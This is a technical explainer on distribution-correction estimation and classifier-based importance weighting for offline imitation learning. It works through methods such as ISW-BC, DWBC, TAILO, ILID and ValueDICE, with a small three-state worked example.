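# Distribution-correction estimation for offline imitation learning: fitting importance weights from unlabelled data, and the error bounds that follow

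## Learning from a few expert demonstrations and many unlabelled ones

Imitation learning trains an agent to behave like an expert, using recordings of the expert and no reward. Engineers use it when a task is easier to demonstrate than to score. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the example of robotic grasping, where demonstrating a grasp is simple but designing a reward function that elicits one can be hard. In offline imitation learning, the learner has a fixed set of recordings and cannot act in the environment while it trains. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) lists hardware wear, limited hardware access and slow resets among the usual reasons for this restriction.

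Expert demonstrations are expensive to collect, so a typical project has few of them. It may well have many other recordings, such as logs from half-trained controllers or operators of mixed skill, but these have no rewards or quality labels. The problem is how to use them to copy the expert better without also copying the bad behaviour in them.

Distribution-correction estimation (DICE) is one family of methods for this problem. These methods weight each recorded state-action pair so that the weighted data resemble the expert's, then train a policy on the weighted data. Simpler related methods fit the weights with only an ordinary classifier. Below, "expert data" means the small set of pairs known to come from the expert, "unlabelled data" means the large ungraded set, and "pooled data" means both sets together.

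### States, actions and occupancies

The standard model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $T(s'|s,a)$ for the probability of landing in $s'$ after taking $a$ in $s$, a distribution $\rho_0$ over starting states, and a reward $r(s,a)$. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, and the return of a policy is its expected discounted total:

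$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

In imitation learning the reward exists, but the learner never observes it.

The occupancy of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\big[\,p_0(s,a) + \gamma\,p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 p_2(s,a) + \cdots\big],$$

where $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent is in $s$ and takes $a$ at step $t$.

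The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first three steps have shares of 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081. Return is then a weighted sum of rewards, $J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, which is a lemma in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008). A policy with the expert's occupancy therefore earns the expert's return under every possible reward function, so $d^\pi = d^E$ is a well-defined target even for a learner that cannot observe rewards.

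A three-state example is enough to show the arithmetic. From the start state, action L leads to state G and action R leads to state B. Both G and B are absorbing, so the agent stays there and makes no further decisions. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. The expert picks L with probability 0.9, while L appears in the pooled data with probability 0.25. The calculation uses no reward, though it may help to think of G as the goal and B as a failure.

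The agent is in the start state only at step zero, so that state has occupancy 0.1 under any policy. The expert splits this into 0.09 on L and 0.01 on R. Later steps make up the remaining 0.9, and the expert spends nine tenths of that in G. The same calculation gives the table's remaining entries, which are for the pooled data.

| | (start, L) | (start, R) | G | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, $d^E$ | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
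| Pooled data, $d^U$ | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.675 |

### Cloning the expert data alone

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as supervised learning. States are the inputs, the expert's actions are the labels, and the learner looks for the policy that makes the labels most likely:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^E}\big[\log \pi(a|s)\big].$$

If the policy can take any form in each state, the solution sets $\pi(a|s)$ to the fraction of the expert's visits to $s$ on which it chose $a$. There are no counts for states the expert never visited, which are most states when there are few demonstrations. The policy's actions in those states depend on how it extrapolates, and the survey *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta et al., 2025) warns that it may "hallucinate" actions. *DemoDICE* (Kim, Seo et al.), which introduced the DICE method of that name, attributes the instability of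 expert-only methods to demonstrations that cover a small fraction of the states and actions.

Gaps in the expert data do more harm because a policy's mistakes change what it sees next. An image classifier's mistake has no effect on which photograph it gets next, but a cloned driver that drifts towards the verge sees a view that the expert's recordings may not contain, and is then more likely to err again. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors compound, with a bound that grows as the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the bound as follows. If a policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step on the expert's own states, and the cost of each step is at most 1, then its total cost over $T$ steps can exceed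 the expert's by up to $T^2\varepsilon$.

The chance of a first mistake at any given step is at most about $\varepsilon$, a first mistake can spoil all the remaining steps, and there are $T$ steps at which it can happen, so the bound is about $\varepsilon T^2$. With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, treating the steps as separate predictions gives an expected 0.1 mistakes. If the policy can't recover from a mistake, it makes about 5 on average, and the bound is 10.

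It is still an open question how generally the quadratic figure applies. Foster and colleagues studied cloning with the logarithmic loss above, for a deterministic expert and a policy class that contains the expert's policy and shares its parameters across time steps. They showed that the gap grows only linearly with the length of the task, and does not grow at all if the total reward stays within a fixed range. Their experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game agreed with this result. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task even when the physical system is stable. It also gives preliminary evidence that expert data with good coverage avoid the problem. The severity therefore depends on the task and the loss, but thin coverage hurts in all these results.

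Two well-known remedies can't be used offline, where the learner has only logged data and can neither query the expert nor run a policy. Ross and colleagues let the learner run its own policy and asked the expert what it would have done in the states the learner reached. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained the policy to match the expert's occupancy directly, which meant running every intermediate policy in the environment to measure its occupancy.

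The three-state world has only one decision, so it cannot show compounding error. With few demonstrations, the clone's error there comes from sampling. Five demonstrations give a cloned probability for L that is a multiple of 0.2, so it cannot equal the expert's 0.9. With probability 0.59, all five demonstrations show L and the clone never takes R.

### Cloning everything

The obvious fix is to clone the pool. More data means fewer unvisited states, and nobody needs to fit any weights. The flaw is that plain cloning gives every sample the same importance, which makes it sensitive to the quality of the demonstrations, as *SynIL* (2026) notes. In the limit of unlimited data the cloned policy is

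$$\pi^U(a|s) = \frac{d^U(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} d^U(s,a')},$$

which in the three-state world picks L a quarter of the time.

One can say exactly how bad this is. Suppose a fraction $\eta$ of the pooled trajectories come from the expert and the rest from some other policy $\pi^\beta$. Syed and colleagues proved that if an agent draws one of several policies at random at the start and follows it throughout, a single ordinary policy exists with the same expected return, and their formula for that policy is the one above. So the clone of the pool earns the average return of the pool, $\eta J(\pi^E) + (1-\eta)J(\pi^\beta)$, and falls short of the expert by

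$$(1-\eta)\,\big(J(\pi^E)-J(\pi^\beta)\big).$$

If one trajectory in a hundred is the expert's, a policy cloned from all the data is still 99% as far from the expert as the non-expert trajectories are. Collecting more data with the same mix does not reduce this gap.

Li, Xu and colleagues, in *Imitation Learning from Imperfection*, found the same term in their analysis of tasks with a fixed number of steps, next to a second term that does vanish as the data grow. They also constructed a task on which the loss is unavoidable. The expert always takes a good action and the other policy a bad one, so the clone errs in proportion to the share of bad labels. They do not claim that cloning the pool is always worse than cloning the expert data, since the extra coverage can outweigh the harm from contamination when the unlabelled policy is nearly as good as the expert.

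### Weighting the pool

The way out is an identity from importance sampling. For any function $f$ of states and actions,

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^E}[f] = \sum_{s,a} d^E(s,a) f(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} d^U(s,a)\,\frac{d^E(s,a)}{d^U(s,a)}\, f(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{d^U}\!\Big[\frac{d^E}{d^U}\, f\Big].$$

An average over the expert's behaviour equals an average over the pooled data in which each pair counts in proportion to the expert ratio $d^E/d^U$, the factor by which the expert produces that pair more often than the pool does. Take $f = \log\pi$ and the left-hand side is the cloning objective. The right-hand side is weighted behavioural cloning,

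$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^U}\big[w(s,a)\log\pi(a|s)\big], \qquad w = \frac{d^E}{d^U},$$

and its solution is the expert's policy, even though most of the samples came from somebody else.

In the three-state world, the expert ratio is $0.09/0.025 = 3.6$ on L, $0.81/0.225 = 3.6$ on G, and 0.133 on R and B. Suppose the pool contains 1,000 recorded first moves, 250 of them L and 750 of them R. After weighting, the L moves count for $250 \times 3.6 = 900$ and the R moves for $750 \times 0.133 \approx 100$. The weighted clone therefore picks L with probability $900/1000 = 0.9$, as the expert does.

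The weights on G and B played no part in that sum, because there is only one thing to do in those states. More generally the ratio factors into two pieces,

$$\frac{d^E(s,a)}{d^U(s,a)} = \frac{d^E(s)}{d^U(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi^E(a|s)}{\pi^U(a|s)},$$

where $d(s)$ is the total occupancy of the state. Within a single state the left-hand factor is the same for every action, so it cancels if the policy is free to differ from state to state. It does matter when the policy is a neural network that has to compromise between states, since it then directs the network's accuracy towards the places the expert goes.

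The identity requires $d^U$ to be positive wherever $d^E$ is, so Li and colleagues, and later Seo and colleagues, include the expert data in the pool. If a fraction $\eta$ of the pool is expert data, $d^U$ is at least $\eta\, d^E$ everywhere, and the ratio $d^E/d^U$ cannot exceed $1/\eta$. This ensures that the ratio exists, but the unlabelled logs are useful only to the extent that whoever collected them did some of what the expert does. Analyses therefore tend to assume that the logs cover the expert's behaviour, an assumption that *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) describes as hard to satisfy in most real tasks. Some of the newest work, such as *Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset*, tries to do without it.

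The ratio $d^E/d^U$ is also unknown, and the learner has only samples from the two distributions, not their densities. The expert samples are the same demonstrations that were too few for behavioural cloning. Estimating the ratio from them relies on the assumption that, with so few examples, learning to distinguish expert-like state-action pairs from the rest generalises better than learning which action to choose.

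### Which distributions a policy can produce

A fitted ratio can be wrong in a way that a learner is able to detect. Multiply the pooled distribution by a set of weights and the result is some distribution over state-action pairs, but it need not be one that any agent could produce by acting in the world. True occupancies satisfy the Bellman flow constraint. For every state $s$,

$$d(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\rho_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{x,b} d(x,b)\,T(s|x,b), \qquad d \ge 0,$$

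where $d(s)$ is again the total occupancy of the state and the sum runs over every state $x$ and action $b$ that could come just before.

The left-hand side is the time spent in $s$. The right-hand side divides that time between starting in $s$ and arriving there from some state, with arrivals multiplied by $\gamma$ because they happen one step later. For the expert's occupancy of G, the right-hand side is $0 + 0.9 \times (0.09 + 0.81) = 0.81$, which equals the left-hand side.

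The converse holds as well, and most of the DICE machinery rests on it. Syed and colleagues proved that any $d$ satisfying the constraint is the occupancy of a policy, namely

$$\pi_d(a|s) = \frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} d(s,a')},$$

and that no other policy has that occupancy. (In states with no occupancy the formula is undefined and the policy can do as it likes.) The proof fixes a policy and writes the constraint as a linear system with one equation and one unknown per state-action pair. Because $\gamma$ is below one, the system has exactly one solution, and the policy's occupancy is a solution. Searching over policies is therefore the same as searching over distributions that obey the constraint. The search over distributions is more convenient, because the constraint is linear in $d$ while the return of a policy is a complicated function of its action probabilities.

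Suppose the fit gets the weights on R, G and B right but puts 2 on L where it should put 3.6. Weighted cloning still runs with these weights. The weighted masses on L and R are 0.05 and 0.01, so the clone picks L with probability 0.83. But the weights violate the flow constraint. They put the time in G at 0.81, when it should be $0.9 \times (0.05 + 0.81) = 0.774$. No policy in this world can spend that much time in G while choosing L so rarely. If we trust the weight on G, the constraint gives the mass that L must have, $0.81/0.9 - 0.81 = 0.09$, and so the correct weight of 3.6. This uses where the agent ended up to correct the estimate of what it did at the start.

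### The parts of a method

Every method of this kind first estimates the expert ratio from samples, usually with a classifier that separates expert pairs from pooled ones, and ends with weighted cloning. In between, a DICE method adjusts the weights to satisfy the flow constraint, at least approximately. Kim and colleagues and Seo and colleagues include this step, while Li and colleagues skip it and clone with the estimated ratio directly.

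The middle step works with the ratio $w = d/d^U$ instead of $d$. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* that matching $d$ to $d^E$ directly requires samples from $d$, and so from every intermediate policy, which an offline learner cannot collect. Rewriting $d$ as $w\,d^U$ turns every average over $d$ into an average over existing recordings. The learner must then also fit a multiplier $\nu(s)$ for each state, which penalises violations of the flow constraint there. The resulting weights, $w^* = d^*/d^U$, need not equal the expert ratio, because the objective may also pull the solution $d^*$ towards the pooled data.

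A full DICE method thus fits functions from three classes: classifiers or ratios over state-action pairs, multipliers over states, and policies. In the three-state world, small tables suffice, with four ratios, three multipliers and one probability. On a robot, the functions are neural networks trained on finite samples, and any of these networks may be unable to represent the function it is meant to fit.

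## Estimating the expert ratio with a classifier

A classifier trained to tell expert pairs from pooled ones gives an estimate of the expert ratio $d^E/d^U$.

Let $c(s,a)$ be the classifier's output, a number between 0 and 1. Training pushes it towards 1 on expert pairs and towards 0 on pooled pairs by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^E}[\log c(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{d^U}[\log(1-c(s,a))],$$

which is the standard log loss with its sign reversed. If $c$ can take any value at every pair, each pair is a separate problem, and its contribution to the objective is $d^E\log c + d^U\log(1-c)$. The derivative is zero when $d^E/c = d^U/(1-c)$. The function is concave, so this is the maximum:

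$$c^* = \frac{d^E}{d^E+d^U}, \qquad \frac{c^*}{1-c^*} = \frac{d^E}{d^U}.$$

The odds $c/(1-c)$ therefore equal the expert ratio. In the three-state world, the best classifier outputs 0.783 on L and G and 0.118 on R and B, which gives the same ratios as before, 3.6 and 0.133.

The objective averages over each set separately, so the sizes of the sets do not change the ratio it estimates. If the loss instead averages over all $n_E$ expert samples and $n_U$ pooled samples together, the classifier's odds estimate $n_E/n_U$ times the ratio. This constant factor does not affect weighted cloning, but it does change which samples pass a fixed threshold on the weights.

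Li and colleagues avoid fitting a density to each set and dividing, because densities over high-dimensional spaces are hard to estimate. Dividing also turns a small error in a small denominator into a large error in the ratio. A classifier doesn't need to model what the two distributions share. For example, in the simulated four-legged "ant" robot task, a common benchmark, the state has 111 numbers and the action has 8. If both distributions were Gaussian with the same covariance, a density model would have to estimate the covariance's 7,140 free entries. The quadratic terms cancel in the logarithm of the ratio, leaving a linear function with 120 coefficients that logistic regression fits directly.

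The classifier is one case of a general estimator due to Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan. An f-divergence measures how far apart two distributions are by $D_f(p\|q) = \mathbb{E}_q[f(p/q)]$, where $f$ is a convex function. The conjugate of $f$ is $f^*(y) = \max_x\,[xy - f(x)]$, so $f(x) \ge xy - f^*(y)$ for every $y$. Put $x = d^E/d^U$, let $y$ be any function $T(s,a)$, and average over the pooled data:

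$$D_f(d^E\|d^U) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{d^E}[T] - \mathbb{E}_{d^U}[f^*(T)].$$

We can estimate the right-hand side from samples because it contains only averages. It equals the divergence when $T = f'(d^E/d^U)$, so maximising over $T$ recovers the ratio. Choosing $f(x) = x\log x - (x+1)\log(x+1)$ and $T = \log c$ gives the classifier's objective, while $f(x) = \tfrac12(x-1)^2$ gives a least-squares fit to the ratio itself. The choice of $f$ determines how heavily the fit penalises errors where the ratio is large.

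### Large ratios

Log loss measures errors in $c$, but cloning uses the weight $c/(1-c)$. At a ratio $w$, a small error in $c$ causes an error about $(1+w)^2$ times as large in the weight. If the true ratio is 100, the correct output is 0.9901. An output 0.001 too low gives a weight of 91, and one 0.001 too high gives 111. The lower output raises the expected loss on that pair by only about 0.00005, when the smallest achievable loss there is about 0.055. At a ratio of 3.6, the same error in $c$ moves the weight by only 0.02.

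Putting the expert data into the pool limits the damage, because it caps the ratio at $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the expert fraction of the pool. The classifier then never needs to output more than $1/(1+\eta)$. Pooling also compresses the ratios below the cap. If $d^O$ is the distribution of the unlabelled data alone, then

$$\frac{d^E}{d^U} = \frac{1}{\eta + (1-\eta)\,d^O/d^E}.$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, a pair that is 100 times as common in the expert data as in the unlabelled data gets a weight of 50.

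The cap is loose when demonstrations are scarce. One of Li and colleagues' tests adds a single expert trajectory to over a thousand from the log of a training run, so the cap is about 1,000. Implementations therefore add further limits. Li and colleagues clip the weights at 5 for Atari games. For robot tasks they add a gradient penalty, which pushes the slope of the classifier's output with respect to its input towards 1 to discourage sudden jumps between neighbouring pairs. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2023), in *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples*, found a similar penalty crucial for their classifier to generalise.

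### Good pairs with a negative label

The classifier's training set marks all the unlabelled data as negative, even though some of them are good. With unlimited data this does no harm, because the ratio $d^E/d^U$ should fall when the unlabelled data contain more expert behaviour.

Overfitting can do a lot of harm when there are few demonstrations. One of Li and colleagues' datasets has one labelled expert trajectory and fifteen unlabelled trajectories, ten from the expert and five in which random actions replace the expert's. Eleven of the sixteen trajectories in the pool are the expert's, so the true ratio on expert pairs is about 16/11, or 1.45. A classifier that memorises the labels gives a weight of 16 to the labelled trajectory and 0 to the other ten expert trajectories, which is the same as cloning the one demonstration. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*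 describes a related failure, in which the decision boundary becomes biased when the unlabelled data far outnumber the expert data, and adds a regularisation term to the classifier's objective.

Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, use a correction from positive-unlabelled learning, which trains classifiers on some known positives and a mixture of unlabelled positives and negatives. Suppose a share $\kappa$ of the unlabelled data is expert behaviour and the rest comes from some other distribution $d^N$, so that $d^O = \kappa d^E + (1-\kappa)d^N$. The loss we would like to minimise is

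$$\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{d^E}[-\log c] + (1-\kappa)\,\mathbb{E}_{d^N}[-\log(1-c)],$$

but there are no samples from $d^N$. Rearranging the mixture replaces the second term with averages over data that the learner does have:

$$L(c) = \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{d^E}[-\log c] + \mathbb{E}_{d^O}[-\log(1-c)] - \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{d^E}[-\log(1-c)].$$

The last term cancels the penalty that the middle term wrongly imposes on hidden expert pairs.

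With the correction, setting the derivative to zero at each pair gives $c = \kappa\, d^E/d^O$, so the output is now proportional to the expert ratio, and the odds $c/(1-c)$ are not. Take the 1,000 recorded first moves from the three-state world, 250 L and 750 R, as the unlabelled data, with $\kappa = 0.2$. The best output is 0.72 on L and 0.027 on R. Weighting by $c$ gives L a total weight of 180 and R a total weight of 20, so the clone picks L with probability 0.9, as the expert does. Weighting by the odds raises that probability to 0.97, because the odds compare the expert with the non-expert part of the data and overweight whatever only the expert does. This error would not appear with a deterministic expert, but the expert here takes R a tenth of the time.

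In practice, $\kappa$ is unknown. The difference between the last two terms of $L(c)$ estimates a non-negative quantity, but can itself be negative on finite samples. If the classifier memorises the expert pairs, the final term tends to minus infinity as the classifier's outputs on them approach 1. Yan and colleagues prevent this by using a method from Kiryo and colleagues that replaces the difference with zero whenever it is negative. Yan and colleagues set $\kappa = 0.2$ and found their results insensitive to it. Xu and colleagues set it to 0.5 on every dataset, including one in which 3,000 of about a million unlabelled transitions come from the expert.

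It is unclear how much the correction helps. Yan and colleagues compared their method with ORIL, an earlier method that turns a classifier's output into a reward and then runs reinforcement learning on the recordings. Of the three main differences between the methods, the positive-unlabelled technique contributed least to the improvement, and the way the policy is extracted contributed most.

### Cloning with the fitted ratio

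The simplest complete method makes no such correction. Li and colleagues call it ISW-BC, for importance-sampling-weighted behavioural cloning.

1. Merge the expert data and the unlabelled data into a pool.
2. Train a classifier with the expert data as positives and the whole pool as negatives. Each demonstration appears under both labels.
3. Compute $w = c/(1-c)$ for every pair in the pool.
4. Discard pairs whose weight is below a threshold $\delta$, and clone the rest in proportion to their weights:

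$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^U}\big[\,w(s,a)\,\mathbb{1}[w(s,a)\ge\delta]\,\log\pi(a|s)\,\big].$$

The threshold is for cases where the classifier ranks the pairs correctly but gets the ratios wrong. Li and colleagues give an example with four pairs, each described by two features. The demonstrations are at $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the unlabelled data are a good pair at $(-\tfrac12,0)$ and a bad pair at $(0,-\tfrac12)$. Logistic regression on these features has optimal coefficients of about $-0.310$ and $0.993$, which give weights of 2.70 and 1.36 for the demonstrations, 1.17 for the good unlabelled pair and 0.61 for the bad one.

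The good pair has a negative label but still gets nearly twice the weight of the bad pair, because its features point in the same direction as those of a demonstration. Any $\delta$ between 0.61 and 1.17 removes only the bad pair. A classifier with a separate free value for every pair would have given each of the two demonstrations a weight of 2 and each unlabelled pair a weight of 0.

A learner that doesn't know which pairs are bad cannot find that interval. Li and colleagues set $\delta = 0$ in their experiments, which keeps every pair at its fitted weight, and report that this works well. On Atari games, they found that a classifier with its own image network did worse than one built on the policy network's features. They suspect that the separate network fitted irrelevant background, while the policy's features focus on what matters for choosing actions.

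### Training the classifier and the policy together

Xu and colleagues' method, discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning (DWBC), makes the classifier depend directly on the policy by giving it $\log\pi(a|s)$ as an extra input. This input is high where the current policy is likely to take the recorded action. In their motivating case, the labelled demonstrations contain only the last parts of expert trajectories, while the unlabelled data contain the first parts along with bad trajectories. The unlabelled states resemble one another and differ from the labelled ones, so states and actions alone give the classifier little basis for picking out the good unlabelled data. DWBC trains the classifier with the positive-unlabelled loss above and updates it once for every hundred policy updates.

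The policy's weights come from an adversarial argument. Xu and colleagues want a classifier that is robust to the worst case, so they add a term that pushes the policy to increase the classifier's loss. The exact gradient contains the factor $\partial c/\partial\log\pi$, which they drop because the policy's side of the problem does not determine it. Adding what remains to $\alpha$ times the ordinary cloning loss gives the weights

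$$\alpha - \frac{\kappa}{c(1-c)} \ \text{ on expert data}, \qquad \frac{1}{1-c}\ \text{ on unlabelled data}.$$

They use $\alpha = 7.5$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, and restrict $c$ to the range from 0.1 to 0.9.

With these settings, the weight of an unlabelled pair ranges from 1.1 to 10, so even the worst behaviour still gets some weight. In the three-state world, with the same 1,000 moves as the unlabelled data, the best classifier reaches both limits, 0.9 on L and 0.1 on R. Labelled expert pairs then get a weight of 1.94. DWBC averages over the two datasets separately, and the resulting policy picks L with probability 0.81. This is much closer to the expert's 0.9 than the 0.25 from cloning everything, but more data would not close the remaining gap. Li and colleagues object more generally that a classifier that takes $\log\pi$ as an input need not estimate a ratio of state-action distributions.

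The extra input can also be used to rank policies without running them. Xu and colleagues took nine trained policies in each of three environments and fed each policy's action probabilities on the expert data to a trained DWBC classifier. The classifier's average output put nearly every pair of policies in the order of their true returns. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) adapts DWBC to data that include demonstrations labelled as bad, by training a second classifier on those demonstrations and subtracting its output from the first one's.

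### Passing scores back along a trajectory

A score for a single state-action pair doesn't reflect what happened later in the trajectory. Yan and colleagues take these later events into account in TAILO (Trajectory-Aware Imitation Learning from Observations), a method for expert data that contain states but no actions. Its classifier $c(s)$ therefore scores only states, and training takes two rounds.

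TAILO first trains a classifier using the positive-unlabelled loss with the fix for negative values. It then averages the classifier's log odds over each unlabelled trajectory and treats the states in the lowest-scoring 80% of trajectories as safe negatives. In the second round, it trains a new classifier to separate the expert states from these negatives. TAILO does not select safe positives in the same way, because a trajectory with one useful stretch may have a low average, whereas a trajectory that scores badly throughout is probably irrelevant.

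With $R(s) = \log[c(s)/(1-c(s))]$ from the second classifier, the weight of the $i$-th pair in a trajectory is

$$W(s_i,a_i) = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\gamma^j \exp\big(\alpha R(s_{i+j})\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a different constant from DWBC's, and Yan and colleagues set it to 1.25. The exponential works as a soft threshold, since states with low odds add almost nothing. The sum passes high scores back to the actions that led to them. On most tasks $\gamma = 0.998$, so an expert-like state fifty steps ahead still counts for 90% of its score. The formula repeats the last state of a recording forever, so that state counts 500 times.

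In the three-state world, scores for states cannot separate L from R because both moves begin in the same state, but the discounted sum along the trajectory can. Suppose the odds equal the true state ratios, which are 1 at the start, 3.6 in G and 0.133 in B. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 1.25$, the weights are 45.6 for L and 1.7 for R, and the clone picks L with probability 0.90. This matches the expert by luck, since $\alpha = 1$ gives 0.835 and $\alpha = 2$ gives 0.97. The weights are a heuristic for finding good segments, and Yan and colleagues found that the method works even when they are not very accurate. The method does assume that the unlabelled data contain expert trajectories, or at least segments of them.

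### Judging an action by where it leads

The expert ratio is zero wherever the expert never goes. Suppose the logs from the three-state world also covered a fourth state X, in which one action leads to the start state and another keeps the agent in X. If the expert never visits X, the ratio gives both actions zero weight, and a policy that reaches X can only extrapolate. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) makes the same criticism, that weighting by the expert's distribution wastes many high-quality demonstrations, and learns to weight actions by their estimated advantage instead.

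Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, propose a simpler rule. Their hypothesis is that in a state outside the expert data, an action that leads to a known expert state is better than a random one. Their method, ILID, trains one classifier on states alone to separate expert from pooled states. When an unlabelled trajectory reaches a state where this classifier's output $c(s)$ is above a small threshold $\sigma$, ILID keeps the $K$ state-action pairs that came before it. In state X it keeps the action that leads to the start. The policy then maximises

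$$\mathbb{E}_{d^U}[w\log\pi(a|s)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{kept}}\big[\mathbb{1}[c(s)<\sigma]\log\pi(a|s)\big].$$

The first term is ISW-BC with $\delta = 0$. The second adds the kept pairs, but only in states that don't look like expert states, because a kept action in an expert state may conflict with what the expert did there. When Yue and colleagues removed this restriction, training became unstable and ineffective.

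They prove a guarantee for an idealised version. The environment is deterministic, the expert is optimal and deterministic, and an episode has $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1. As well as the demonstrations, the learner has extra transitions, each leading in one step from a possible start state to a state where some demonstration begins. The policy copies the expert in the states of the demonstrations, follows the extra transitions in the other start states they cover, and acts at random everywhere else. The imitation gap, which is the expert's expected return minus the policy's, is then at most

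$$H\varepsilon_o + (\Delta+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon_e(1-\varepsilon_s)}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_e$ is the chance that a start state is missing from the demonstrations, $\varepsilon_s$ the chance that it is missing from the extra transitions, and $\varepsilon_o$ the chance that it is missing from both. $\Delta$ is the largest difference in the expert's return between two start states.

The first term covers start states about which the learner has no information, where it may lose all $H$ rewards. The second covers start states from which it can step back to a demonstration. This detour takes one step, which loses at most 1 in reward, and the expert's return from the new state is at most $\Delta$ lower. The probability of needing the detour is at most $\varepsilon_e$ and at most $1-\varepsilon_s$, so it is at most the square root of their product.

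With enough extra transitions, the gap for $|S|$ states and $n_e$ demonstrations is of order $\sqrt{|S|/n_e}$ or $|S|H/n_e$, whichever is smaller. Cloning the demonstrations alone achieves only the second rate. The first has no $H$ in it because it treats $\Delta$ as a constant. Since each reward can be as large as 1, $\Delta$ can be nearly as large as $H$, and the bound then grows with the length of the episode. The first rate therefore keeps mistakes from compounding over long episodes in tasks where the expert does about equally well from every start.

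The practical method also goes well beyond the theorem, which covers only single steps back to the beginning of a demonstration. With $K$ above 1, ILID would keep some of the moves that stay in X as well as the one that leaves. This seems to matter little on the tasks that Yue and colleagues tried, where performance rose with $K$ and then levelled off, for values up to 100. Random transitions are a more serious concern, because a poor action that reaches an expert state by luck also passes the test. The rule also needs unlabelled trajectories that reach states like the expert's. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this limit, though the requirement is weaker than the overlap in both states and actions that the expert ratio needs.

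## Fitting weights that some policy could produce

A DICE method searches for the distribution closest to the expert's among those that obey the Bellman flow constraint. Data weighted by a classifier need not obey this constraint. DICE was first used to predict how well a policy would perform without running it.

### From evaluating a policy to imitating an expert

*DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019) estimates the return of a known policy $\pi$ from recordings of other, possibly unknown, policies. The ratio $d^\pi/d^D$, where $d^D$ is the distribution of the recorded pairs, is enough for this, because averaging the recorded rewards with these weights gives the average reward of $\pi$. Earlier methods for fitting this ratio needed the recording policy's probability of choosing each action, which logs rarely contain.

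DualDICE starts from the fact that $\tfrac12 m x^2 - n x$ is smallest at $x = n/m$. With $m = d^D$ and $n = d^\pi$ at every pair, the ratio is the function $x(s,a)$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[x^2] - \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[x].$$

The second average is over the behaviour of $\pi$, which nobody has recorded. To remove it, Nachum and colleagues write $x$ as a difference between the values of another function $\nu$ at successive steps:

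$$x(s,a) = \nu(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T,\,a'\sim\pi}[\nu(s',a')].$$

The occupancy $d^\pi$ weights step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, so the part subtracted at each step cancels the part added at the next one. Only step zero survives:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[x] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\rho_0,\,a_0\sim\pi}[\nu(s_0,a_0)].$$

Every remaining average uses recorded transitions, recorded start states and the known action probabilities of $\pi$. Once $\nu$ is fitted, the difference equals the ratio. In the three-state world, with the expert as $\pi$ and the pooled data as the recordings, $\nu$ is 36 on L and G and 1.33 on R and B. The difference in G is $36 - 0.9\times 36 = 3.6$, which is the expert ratio.

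Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, turned this into an imitation method called ValueDICE. The policy is now unknown, and the aim is to make its occupancy match the expert's. They measure the mismatch with the KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \mathbb{E}_p[\log(p/q)]$, which is the f-divergence with $f(x) = x\log x$. A standard identity expresses it as an optimisation problem:

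$$-\mathrm{KL}(d^\pi\|d^E) = \min_x\; \log\mathbb{E}_{d^E}[e^{x}] - \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[x].$$

The same change of variables removes the average over $d^\pi$, which leaves

$$\max_\pi\min_\nu\; \log\mathbb{E}_{d^E}\Big[e^{\nu(s,a)-\gamma\mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')]}\Big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_0,\pi}[\nu(s_0,a_0)].$$

For a fixed policy, the best $\nu(s,a)$ is the discounted future total of $\log(d^\pi/d^E)$. It is high for actions that lead to state-action pairs the policy visits more often than the expert does, and the policy improves by avoiding those actions. ValueDICE can compute this objective from only the expert's transitions and some start states, whereas Ho and Ermon's method has to run the policy.

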